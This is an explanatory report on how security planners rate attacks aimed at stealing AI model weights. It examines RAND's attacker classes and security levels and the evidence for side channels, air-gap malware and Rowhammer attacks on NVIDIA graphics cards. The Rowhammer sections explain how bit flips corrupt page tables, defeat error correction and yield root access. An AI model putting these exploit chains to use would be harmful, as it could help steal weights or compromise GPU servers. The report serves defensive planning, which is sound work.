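# Laboratory Attacks and Attacks Seen in Use: How Threat Ratings for AI Model Weights Should Treat Them

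## What is the difference between an attack shown to work and an attack seen in use?

Security planners at companies that develop AI models rate how feasible each way of stealing a model would be for each kind of attacker. Their evidence comes from laboratory research that demonstrates attacks and from investigations of what attackers have done to real victims. Some attacks appear in both, but others have been studied extensively by researchers and have little or no public record of use.

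In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported flipping eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. A single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

Between February and October 2024, Canadian Connor Moucka and his co-conspirators used stolen login credentials to reach the data of at least 165 customers of one cloud provider. Krebs on Security (2026) identified the provider as Snowflake. The US Justice Department, in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* (2026), put the ransoms at over $2.5 million and the victim companies' losses at over $9.5 million.

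Neither case involved the theft of an AI model. The researchers damaged models and copied nothing, and the thieves wanted records they could sell or hold to ransom. A planner estimating how likely either method is to lead to the theft of a company's model therefore has to extrapolate, either from one graphics card or from a crime spree. It may well be right to score the passwords higher, as instinct suggests, but that instinct combines several different reasons, and some of them hold for one class of attacker but not for another.

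### What a planner rates

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists 38 attack vectors that could lead to a model's weights. An attack vector is one distinct way of getting to an asset, such as bribing an employee or reading a key from leaked radio signals. It counts even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights. A feasibility rating scores how likely a given class of attacker is to carry out a given attack vector successfully, and RAND's scale runs from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

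The classes of attacker are RAND's as well. They sort operations by "operational capacity", OC for short, so the same intelligence agency can appear in one class on an ordinary day and in a higher one when its government badly wants something. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, reprint the full definitions, which come down to this:

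| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
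| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-backed group | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

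RAND pairs these with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of the same number. Budgets grow a thousandfold between OC3 and OC5, so an attack that needs a specialist laboratory and a year of preparation may be out of reach for a criminal gang but a minor expense for a state. Each attack vector therefore gets five ratings, and evidence that is enough for one rating may be nearly useless for another.

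The hard cases are mostly physical. A side channel is information that leaks through a physical or timing effect of a computation rather than through its intended output. Compromising emanations (TEMPEST) are electromagnetic, acoustic or optical signals from equipment that reveal the data it handles. Rowhammer, which caused the flipped bits mentioned above, is a memory fault in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. It alters data and does not leak any by itself, but it can still help a thief if the altered bits control who can read which data.

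### Four grades of evidence

An attack's evidence grade is the strongest kind of evidence that exists for it. The lowest grade is theory, an argument or calculation that the attack should work. The next is proof of concept, a demonstration, usually by researchers, that the attack works under stated conditions. The third is a realistic demonstration, in which researchers or a red team (testers who play the attacker) test the attack against a production system or a faithful copy of one. The highest is observed use, or use "in the wild", which is documented use by a real adversary against a real victim.

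A proof of concept shows that a theoretical attack works on a real target. Before 2025, there were decent reasons to doubt that Rowhammer would work on separate graphics cards. Their memory takes up to four times as long to respond as an ordinary processor's and refreshes more often, so an attacker can access it fewer times before the cells recover their charge. In 2025, researchers showed that Rowhammer could still work when they used it to flip eight bits on a card anyone can buy.

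A proof of concept usually doesn't show whether an attacker could obtain the prerequisites. Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs code on the victim's own graphics card as a co-tenant, meaning another customer on the same physical machine or processor. They also assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect some flipped bits and correct others. These assumptions aren't far-fetched, since some cloud providers let customers switch ECC off. But researchers can set up such conditions themselves, whereas a thief has to find the right machine and get onto it while the victim's data is there. Hahn, Cyprus and colleagues (2024), in *The EMB3D Threat Model for Embedded Devices*, use the term "proof of concept" more strictly than is common. They apply it only once someone has shown that the necessary information is obtainable and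 the assumptions are reasonable.

In a realistic demonstration, the testers have to obtain the attack's prerequisites themselves, and the better demonstrations add an active defender. The newest Rowhammer result shows why a defender matters. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked an A6000 with ECC switched on and caused an uncorrectable memory error about once an hour. Each error disables the card until somebody resets it. This is a nuisance in a laboratory, but in a data centre hourly crashes are likely to attract an engineer, and the attack has to succeed before the engineer removes the card.

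An attack seen in use shows that a real attacker chose that method over others, which no experiment can show. Researchers pick an attack because it is new or interesting, and a red team may pick one because the client asked for it. Moucka's group could choose from the whole range of criminal techniques, and it used stolen passwords. Such a choice is evidence of how the attacker judged cost and convenience.

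Even so, an attack's use against one asset is evidence of a threat to another only with an argument for why it should carry over. The Snowflake thieves took terabytes of data, and RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes too, so size alone would not have stopped them. But they took the data from 165 separate customers, and a company that keeps its weights on a few closely monitored servers is a different kind of target. In its threat-modelling guide *Question 2*, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense still advises planners to include techniques that attackers have used on similar technology for other purposes, because an intruder can reuse them.

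The same guide sorts threats into two categories, what *could* happen and what *has* happened. It puts exploits that worked in a controlled environment in the first category, alongside brainstormed ones. This gives the attack that flipped eight bits the same standing as an untested idea, whereas a scale with four grades separates them.

### Possible, achievable, worth choosing

A single feasibility score can hide three separate questions. Can anyone do this at all? Can this attacker do it to this target? Would this attacker bother? If each answer is a probability, the score is roughly their product:

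$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{achievable} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{achievable})$$

RAND's score combines the same three things: the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to do so.

Some invented numbers show how multiplying the three estimates into one score hides which of them is low. Suppose an electromagnetic leak certainly exists (1.0), a state agency could very probably exploit it (0.8), and the agency would seldom bother because easier routes are open (0.1). The product is 0.08. Now suppose a software flaw is suspected but unconfirmed (0.2), and the agency would have an even chance of exploiting it (0.5) and would readily use it (0.8). The product is again 0.08, but the two vectors call for quite different work. A month of testing could raise the software flaw's score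 to 0.4 or lower it to zero. Testing the leak again would teach the planner nothing, since its low score depends entirely on the easier routes. If the company closes those routes and the agency's willingness rises to 0.5, the leak's score also rises to 0.4, although the leak itself hasn't changed.

An attack's absence from the record is a poor reason to give it a low rating, mainly because the record shows what attackers chose while passwords were easy to steal. A company that aims to reach SL4 or SL5 is planning for a time when its own passwords no longer are. RAND seems to have seen the problem, because its definition concerns attackers' willingness to use an attack "when necessary to steal model weights", rather than what they prefer today.

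The grades of evidence correspond loosely to the three questions. A proof of concept shows that the attack is possible. A realistic demonstration helps show whether it is achievable, at least for people with the testers' skills and budget. Observed use helps answer all three questions, but only for the kind of attacker and victim involved.

An attack can become far more achievable while its grade stays at proof of concept. In 2025 the Rowhammer researchers left ECC-protected cards for future work, and NVIDIA recommended ECC as the primary defence. A planner whose cards had ECC on could reasonably have put the chance of success near zero. In 2026 Lin and colleagues reported up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the 2025 attack with ECC off, then showed that an attacker could escalate privileges on an A6000 with ECC on. Both studies used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, so a company whose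 models run on server chips such as the H100, which use HBM memory, cannot assume the result applies to its chips.

### Where planners disagree

Some people would base threat ratings mainly on what attackers are seen to do. *Who Is the Opponent?*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, starts from the premise that a defender first needs to know who the enemies are, and the public record is the obvious place to look. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, attackers first got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of the latest breaches and through credential abuse in 13%. Counting credential abuse at any stage of the attack raises its share to 39%, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues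 consulted thought that even OC1 attackers could feasibly use exposed credentials.

A planner who rates threats only by whether an attack has been shown to work may spend heavily on defending against attacks nobody uses. Shielding a server room does not make up for a weak password policy. RAND's SL5 includes noise injection and deliberate time delays against side channels, along with a completely isolated network for storing the weights. The experts RAND consulted argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce a company's productivity and collaboration.

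The other camp answers that the record covers only attackers who got caught. The detection probability, the chance that one use of an attack would be noticed and publicly reported, may be very low for the best attackers. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced attacks. RAND also estimated that defences against the most capable attackers may take about five years to develop and deploy, so a company that waits for the first public victim will start far too late. Hahn and colleagues make a similar argument about embedded devices in critical infrastructure, which stay in service so long that their designers have to plan for expected future threats as well as current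 ones.

Rating attacks by whether they have been observed mistakes a lack of reports for safety. But appealing to unseen attackers without any limit protects every attack from a low score, however far-fetched, because nobody can show that a secret operation did not happen. In practice, the limit depends on the class of attacker. Criminals who extort their victims and advertise stolen data on forums, as Moucka's group did, leave a trail, so a long absence of reports about a technique does count against rating it highly for OC1 to OC3. A state that has copied a rival's weights has every reason to keep that secret. Similarly, RAND's experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, and side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which their opinions differed most.

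## How did RAND's report on model weights rate attacks with little public record of use?

In 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time had leaked irreversibly. That was too little evidence to rate 38 attack vectors for five classes of attacker, so RAND relied on expert judgement. It used the public record mainly to decide what the experts should rate, and to overrule them when documented cases contradicted their ratings.

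RAND interviewed 32 people for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were prominent security experts from industry, six were government security specialists working on national security, four were independent AI experts and two were experts on insider threats. For attacks that mostly intelligence agencies would use, the ratings depend heavily on the six government specialists, who are the most likely to have seen classified cases.

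### How an attack got onto the list

RAND gathered candidates from published work and from the experts' suggestions, then looked for evidence that somebody had used each one successfully against a real digital system. Any one of these was enough to include it:

- public evidence of successful use in the real world
- a majority of the experts who commented on it calling it nascent but likely, which is how several AI-specific attacks got in
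- testimony from several experts that real cases exist but are not public, which covered a few advanced attacks used by some states

When RAND had no direct evidence that an attack had been used, it cited similar cases from elsewhere. For example, on whether someone could work out a model's weights from its answers, it cited an old mobile-phone authentication algorithm whose secret key an attacker could extract by running the algorithm repeatedly.

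This rule is generous, which is probably right for a list, because an implausible vector can still get a score of 1 later, whereas an omitted vector gets no score and perhaps no countermeasure. But outsiders can check only some of the support for including a vector. They can look up a public case but not a secret one described in the interviews, and "nascent but likely" can describe an attack that exists only in theory. RAND states that attackers have used the vast majority of its vectors in real environments, but it does not label each vector with the kind of support it has. A planner who wants to know why side channels are on the list has to go through the examples one by one.

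### What a score means

RAND scored the attack vectors in several rounds. Experts first gave their own estimates from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where experts debated the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but a score nobody challenged may have been one that few people examined. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average.

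RAND did define carefully what the experts were estimating, and several parts of the definition matter a lot for attacks with a thin record.

The score covers a single operation, so an attack with a low score can still pose a serious risk if a state tries it repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 40%. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

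Each score is supposed to reflect the member of the class most capable of that particular attack. OC3, for example, contains both criminal gangs and insiders. A gang on another continent has little hope of placing an antenna near a server, but an employee with a pass to the building might manage it, so OC3's score for that attack should reflect the employee.

The victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences. At that level passwords are often eight characters long, the second login factor may be a text message, and the weights sit mainly in an ordinary cloud provider's data centre. If an attack consists of defeating a specific defence, however, the experts were to assume that the defence is there. For an attack on an isolated network, they would therefore assume that the network is isolated. The assumption is less clear for a radio leak, where an expert could reasonably picture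 a server with no shielding.

Partial success counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. For side channels, this is the most important part of the definition. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. But an attacker who reads the encryption key has also made progress, and a 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

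Finally, RAND's score combines whether an attack is possible, achievable and worth choosing into one number. On the first question, RAND asks whether the weakness exists in this target, which is a stricter test than whether the attack can work anywhere. A reader cannot tell from a score of 2 which of the three answers is low.

The question of willingness is also hard to apply to the chosen victim, because it is about what an attacker would do "when necessary". An attacker would almost never need to read radio leaks from a company with SL1 defences, because a convincing email would do. An expert who takes "when necessary" literally assumes the easier routes are closed and gives a high score, while an expert who pictures the average company gives a low one, and both readings fit the instructions. Some of the disagreement over side channels may come from this ambiguity rather than from a dispute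 about physics, although the published scores are not enough to distinguish the two.

### Why the step from 1 to 2 matters most

A countermeasure belongs in the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 for the attack vector. If a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, its countermeasures enter at SL4. Raising the OC4 score from 2 to 5 would not change that, but raising the OC3 score from 1 to 2 would move the countermeasures down to SL3, where many more companies would have to pay for them. RAND counts eight vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5.

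The choice of experts can also decide whether an attack gets the lowest score. In an invented example, all 32 interviewees rate a secretive attack. The six government specialists give it a 4 and everyone else gives it a 1. The average is 1.56, which rounds to 2, so the countermeasure is included. With only three government specialists on a panel of the same size, the average is 1.28 and the countermeasure is left out, even though the attack is just as feasible. RAND's averaging was looser than this, but any method that pools opinions has the same weakness when only a few people have the relevant knowledge.

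Besides applying the threshold, RAND considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a level needs, and it revised the levels through further rounds of consultation. A countermeasure's level is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to the score behind it.

### A rule that mostly removes low scores

RAND set aside an expert's score when existing evidence directly contradicted it. RAND gives the example of an expert who rates an attack as infeasible for a class of attacker when several members of that class have already carried it out.

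In practice, as long as the evidence consists of incidents, the rule can overturn only low scores. A recorded attack can refute a rating of "infeasible", but an attack missing from incident reports may still be feasible, because attackers may have used it secretly or not needed it yet.

The size of the effect depends on the scores that remain. Say six experts rate an attack 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for OC4, an average of 2. Investigators then document several cases, and the three scores of 1 are dropped, which raises the average to 3. But the cases showed only that 1 was too low, not that 4 was a better score than 2, and the three experts who gave a 1 may have known a good deal about how hard the attack is. Raising their scores to 2 would have been consistent with the evidence and produced an average of 2.5.

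Evidence against an attack's feasibility comes from outside the incident record. A skilled red team may fail repeatedly, a manufacturer may remove the weakness, or a calculation may show that a channel is too slow. The point about the size of the weights is evidence of this kind. RAND's rule covers any score that evidence directly disputes, so RAND could discard a high score on these grounds, but its only example is of a score that was too low.

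### Sorting the side-channel examples

RAND supports its side-channel vector with ten entries. They look like a solid body of evidence until one sorts them by evidence grade:

| Evidence grade | What the entries contain |
|---|---|
| Observed use, with particular cases | CIA microphones below the Egyptian embassy that picked up emanations from a cipher machine; cases of industrial espionage in a book on information warfare |
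| Observed use, in general terms | US attacks and defences since the Second World War; a 1988 US Navy manual stating that foreign governments continually exploit emanations; a pointer to real examples in a security textbook |
| Realistic demonstration | None |
| Proof of concept | Decryption keys read from outside a room; secret keys taken from Apple processors; passwords inferred from the sound of typing; leaks between parts of shared or multi-processor graphics systems |
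| Theory | More specialised attacks on AI models, expected in the future by analogy with attacks on encryption keys |

The vector clearly belongs on the list, since the embassy case alone meets the requirement for public evidence of use. The score these entries justify is much harder to determine. The named uses are old. The source for the embassy operation is a history of 1943 to 1970, and the book on information warfare dates from 1996. The entries about graphics processors or AI models are all proof of concept or theory, so no entry documents an attack in use against the relevant hardware.

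This also limits the one-way rule. The embassy operation shows that states can exploit emanations, but it doesn't refute a score of 1 for a modern data centre. RAND asked about current feasibility, and a data centre full of graphics processors is a very different target from a cipher machine in an office.

RAND's report describes no case in which testers tried to steal a key through a side channel from a working AI data centre, or from a faithful copy of one, with ordinary noise and guards around it. A planner would learn more about whether the attack is achievable from such a test than from another dozen laboratory papers. RAND notes that thousands of such papers exist.

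Grouping makes the problem worse, because one score for the whole vector is bound to be wrong for some of the attacks in it. The vector includes radio signals, power use, sound, light and the memory caches that customers share in a cloud, which have little in common for an attacker. Reading a cache requires running code on the right machine, which an attacker may be able to rent. Reading radio leaks requires somebody nearby with equipment. Listening to a keyboard may require only malware on an employee's phone.

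Closely related attacks appear under other headings. RAND lists Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that leak data through the side effects of speculative execution, under flaws that vendors have not fully patched. It notes that it is uncertain how much anyone has exploited them in the wild, and that researchers found the first fully weaponised exploit only in 2021, three years after the flaws became public. RAND lists a leak of private graphics memory, disclosed in January 2024, among the AI-specific attacks. Rowhammer has no vector of its own. A Rowhammer attack that flips bits to gain privileges would fit best under "expanding illegitimate access", where the examples are mostly stolen passwords, and it would get the same score as they do.

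RAND's examples for breaking into protected hardware are even weaker than its examples for side channels. It cites freezing memory chips to preserve the keys in them, removing a chip's cover, disturbing its clock or voltage, and firing a laser at a transistor. These are real techniques, and hobbyists have used one of them to get past copy protection on arcade machines. But none of the examples is a documented theft by a spy agency, the kind of attacker RAND has in mind for this vector.

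### Isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker has to carry data across the gap. The evidence that attackers do this is far better than the evidence that they use side channels. RAND cites a survey by the security company ESET, which found 17 sets of malware over 15 years that were built to cross air gaps with USB devices. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. One of RAND's experts said that classified air-gapped networks also communicate with the internet by accident about 300 times a year, which gives intruders more openings.

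The same entry also covers malware that is already inside an isolated network and sends data out as ultrasound through a computer's speakers, as radio waves from a disk cable, or as a Wi-Fi signal produced by the memory. These are laboratory demonstrations, and RAND notes that data usually leaves by USB drive. But RAND gives the entry one score for each class of attacker, so a score supported by the 17 documented toolkits applies to ultrasound as much as to infected USB sticks. A company that blocks its USB ports has dealt with nearly everything ESET saw. The remaining methods have no record of use, and RAND did not score them separately.

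RAND lists badBIOS, an espionage toolkit called Ramsay, and "others" as cases of malware that communicates across an air gap, citing an academic experiment for the "others". The badBIOS example needs more support, because its only source is a 2013 news article whose headline calls the malware "mysterious". A planner should want a technical analysis of a sample or a known victim before counting badBIOS as observed use. Given the ESET survey, removing it would hardly affect the evidence for the vector as a whole, but it would weaken the case that attackers have used the more exotic channels.

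### What companies are supposed to do about emanations

RAND's overviews of SL1 to SL3 contain no measure aimed specifically at emanations. At SL4 the weights must be protected from eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks", mostly through physical separation. Machines that hold the weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. No one may bring phones or laptops near them. Cloud providers qualify only if they can offer at least a separate room. The weights must also be on servers used for nothing else, which removes co-tenants and the side channels they could use.

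Full protection comes only at SL5, where RAND asks for security equivalent to what the US government requires for top-secret compartmented information and refers companies to the specifications for building facilities that hold it. Besides the noise and delays on outside connections, the time a model takes to answer must not depend on the values of its weights, since an attacker could otherwise learn something about them by timing the answers.

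A strict reading of the threshold would put every countermeasure to side channels in one level, because the vector has one score for each class. RAND instead put the cheap countermeasures at SL4 and the expensive ones at SL5. This is sensible, and it means RAND was distinguishing between easy and hard side-channel attacks, which share a score within each class.

SL3 includes no such measures, which suggests that side channels scored 1, or close to it, for criminal gangs and insiders. Cost cannot be the main reason, because the equipment that Daniel Genkin and colleagues used in 2016 to extract keys from outside a room cost $3,000, less than a third of even an OC2 attacker's budget. Gangs may lack the expertise or have nobody near the building, and they have no reason to try while passwords are easier to steal. If the score is low because gangs lack expertise or people nearby, it should be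 fairly stable, but if it is low because passwords are easier to steal, it should rise once the company secures them.

RAND warns against any reasoning from the price of an attack when the attacker is a state. An agency that has already built the equipment and trained the people pays only for the next use, which may cost very little. This is a good argument for giving OC4 and OC5 higher scores than the laboratory papers alone would justify, but it applies only to capabilities that a state has built. The public evidence does not show which states have built side-channel capabilities against AI hardware.

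### What changed in the 2026 follow-up

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on 20 July 2026, applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 attack vectors and classes 38 as inherited and six as new. Of the two vectors that most divided the experts in 2024, side-channel attacks are still listed, but direct access to large numbers of undisclosed software flaws no longer has its own entry.

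The standard of evidence for listing a vector became looser. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a five-part test: a vector must directly advance the attacker, be feasible "and/or" have empirical evidence of feasibility, need its own security measures, differ from the 2024 vectors or need adapting, and be distinguishable to professionals from the other vectors. Documented use helps a vector pass but is not required, and the test no longer specifies how many experts must vouch for an attack without public cases. The account of the method also does not repeat the rule about setting aside scores that evidence contradicts.

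Twenty experts answered yes or no to whether each attack vector was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a scale of 1 to 5. On any simple conversion, a vector that half the experts call feasible scores near 3. A vector that every expert gives a modest chance could score 5, if they all think a modest chance is enough for a yes. The score therefore measures agreement more than likelihood. This matters little for stolen passwords, where experts agree anyway, but it matters a lot for side channels, because sharp disagreement and a shared belief in moderate feasibility can produce the same score.

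To defend against emanations at level 4, the follow-up calls for radio-frequency shielding, monitoring for radio side channels and deliberate noise, whereas the 2024 report left full protection to SL5. The difference is largely due to the asset being protected. Emanations leak data slowly, which protects terabytes of weights but hardly protects a valuable training technique that may fit into a few sentences. Planners should not apply the stricter requirement to weights on the assumption that new evidence of attacks prompted it.

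Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as emanation shielding were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts may know of cases that the others do not, in which case their opinion deserves more weight than an average gives it. But they have also worked in buildings where shielding is compulsory, and people tend to regard the precautions they are used to as necessary. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The panel also had little specialist knowledge to settle it, since only three of the 20 participants listed hardware security as an area of expertise, and one listed radio-frequency attacks.

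## What has Rowhammer been shown to do to graphics processors?

When RAND published its ratings in 2024, nobody had publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. By August 2026, researchers had used it on an NVIDIA workstation card, with the recommended defence switched on, to give an ordinary user's program full control of the computer. They have not made it work on the kind of memory that the largest data-centre accelerators use. For a company guarding a frontier model, the lack of a working attack on that memory probably matters more than how many bits researchers have flipped on other cards.

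### Why bits flip

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip must open the whole row, and each opening drains a little charge from the rows beside it. Charge also leaks by itself, so the hardware regularly refreshes every row by rewriting it. If an attacker opens one row often enough between refreshes of its neighbour, a capacitor in the neighbour can lose enough charge to change its bit. The attacker never accesses the neighbouring row, so the software rules that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent this.

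The number of row openings needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed the capacitors more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites about 139,000 for DDR3, an older kind of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power variety. In their GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues measured a minimum of about 12,300 on the A6000 graphics card. The card refreshes each row every 23 milliseconds. In that time, it can open rows about 500,000 times in each bank, a block of rows that can have only one open at once. An attacker therefore needs less than 3% of the openings the hardware allows.

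Manufacturers defend against Rowhammer mainly with target row refresh. A tracker inside the chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers can overload it with decoys.

ECC acts after bits have flipped. On the A6000, one extra byte protects each 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different bit, in which case the hardware flips a bit that was correct. This corrupts the data silently, since nothing crashes and the log records a successful correction.

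Graphics memory seemed a poor target for reasons besides its slow response and frequent refreshes. NVIDIA doesn't publish how addresses correspond to rows, and it hides physical addresses even from privileged software, so an attacker couldn't look up which rows were neighbours. Researchers usually study memory chips on a test rig, and no open rig existed for GDDR6. These obstacles made the experiment difficult, but they weren't evidence that the memory could resist Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout by timing memory accesses, and they made up for the slow memory by running many threads in parallel, which graphics processors are built to do.

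### From ruined models to control of the computer

Finding the first eight bit flips took about 30 hours per memory bank. Lin and colleagues tried four of them on five image-recognition models. Two of the four ruined every model; ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two made almost no difference.

The reason is the position of the bit. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number of the form

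$$w = \pm\, 2^{\,e-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

For any weight smaller than 2, the top bit of the exponent $e$ is 0. Flipping it adds 16 to $e$ and multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. A flip in $m$ never changes the weight by more than half its value.

This is fairly crude sabotage, since users soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. Three groups disclosed more ambitious attacks in April 2026. One was GDDRHammer. The other two, GeForge (Wan, Guo and colleagues) and GPUBreach (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), appear in papers of the same names.

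All three target the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations and so determine what memory the program can access. NVIDIA cards keep these tables in their own memory, where hammering can alter them. The attacker tries to flip a bit so that one of its own page table entries points to another page table. It can then edit that table freely and read or write anything in the card's memory.

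GDDRHammer and GeForge can extend from the card to the rest of the computer only if the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, is off. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on, because the card must still be able to write to a few buffers it shares with NVIDIA's driver, and the driver used their contents without checking them. Lin and colleagues planted false values in those buffers and became root, the account with unrestricted access.

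GPUThor, from the same University of Toronto laboratory as GPUHammer and GPUBreach, came in August. The counts in this table are those each group reported for its own attack:

| Attack | Flips or errors | ECC | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 8 flips in four banks of an A6000 | Off | Near-total loss of accuracy in image models |
| GDDRHammer, April 2026 | 129 flips per bank on average | Off | Read and write access to all of the computer's memory, IOMMU off |
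| GeForge, April 2026 | Over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060 | Off | Root, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach, April 2026 | 34 flips in six banks of an A6000 | Off | Root, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | 72,768 to 377,552 flips per gigabyte on four cards | Off | Root in 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, IOMMU on |
| GPUThor, August 2026 | 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of an A6000 | On | Root after about four days, IOMMU on |

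The rows are only roughly comparable, because the groups used different specimens and hammered for different lengths of time. Second-hand figures can also differ from the original ones. For example, the GPUThor paper lists 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while Hu and colleagues' own GDDRHammer paper gives 129.

More flips mainly save the attacker time, because only flips in certain positions are useful. Nine of the 34 flips in GPUBreach were suitable, or about one for every three hours of searching. Once a suitable flip was found, taking over the card's memory took less than 20 seconds. When Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of exploit on an A6000, it took almost 22 hours from start to finish with the 2025 hammering method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor.

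All of GPUHammer's bit flips came from one A6000, which left doubt about whether other cards were vulnerable, and the conference reviewers of GPUBreach raised the same concern about that attack. Hu and colleagues resolved much of this doubt by testing 25 cards and finding nearly all the A6000s among them vulnerable. GeForge extended the results to a mass-market desktop card, the RTX 3060, with 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

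Lin and colleagues rented three of their four cards in the cloud and attacked them inside virtual machines they controlled. The attacks show that an ordinary user can become root on a rented machine, but not that one customer can break into another's machine.

### What happened to NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA recommended ECC in July 2025. It added that the risk depended on the memory, the platform and the settings, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. The advice was reasonable at the time, because all eight known flips were isolated single-bit errors, which ECC corrects. Turning ECC on reduced the card's usable memory by about 6% and its speed by up to 10%.

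Some simple arithmetic shows both why the advice was good and why it didn't last. ECC fails only when at least two flips land in the same 16 bytes. A gigabyte holds about 67 million such groups; call that number $W$. If $F$ flips per gigabyte land at random, the expected number of groups hit twice is about

$$\frac{F^2}{2W}$$

At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, one would expect one double flip among about 11,000 A6000s. At GDDRHammer's rate, one would expect one for every two or three cards, and at GPUThor's, about 4,700 on each card. The formula agrees well with the counts made with ECC off. It predicts 49 double flips in the part of the A6000 that Lin and colleagues hammered, and they found 53. For the more vulnerable A5000, it predicts 265, and they found 306.

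ECC was no weaker in 2026 than in 2025. It had been adequate because flips were rare, but the failures it can't correct grow with the square of the flip rate. Rating the threat "low, because ECC is on" would have left a planner with no condition to monitor. A planner who instead wrote "low, as long as two flips almost never land together" could have redone the calculation in April 2026 and seen that the margin was nearly gone, four months before GPUThor became public. Researchers had also already defeated ECC on several generations of ordinary computer memory.

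Lin and colleagues gained root access with error correction (ECC) on only on the A6000. They couldn't test the other three cards with ECC on because the cloud provider didn't let them switch it on. The provider's ordinary customers couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice to use ECC on those cards either. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports root access with ECC on for all four cards.

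The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. One way to finish it used the silent corruption and led to root access even with the IOMMU on, but the campaign produced only one such error. The other way used double errors and requires the IOMMU to be off. Double errors were much more common, and 26 of the 94 fell in useful positions. After a double error, the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stops it, and the researchers needed less than one millisecond.

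An attacker seeking root can mostly avoid GPUThor's hourly crashes. During the four days of preparation, the researchers located the component flips separately, without setting off uncorrectable errors. An administrator could still see a rise in corrected errors. Lin and colleagues suggest watching for it, though they found that the counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors. A company therefore has a fair chance of noticing the preparation if it collects these counts and investigates sudden increases, but may miss it if it only responds to crashes.

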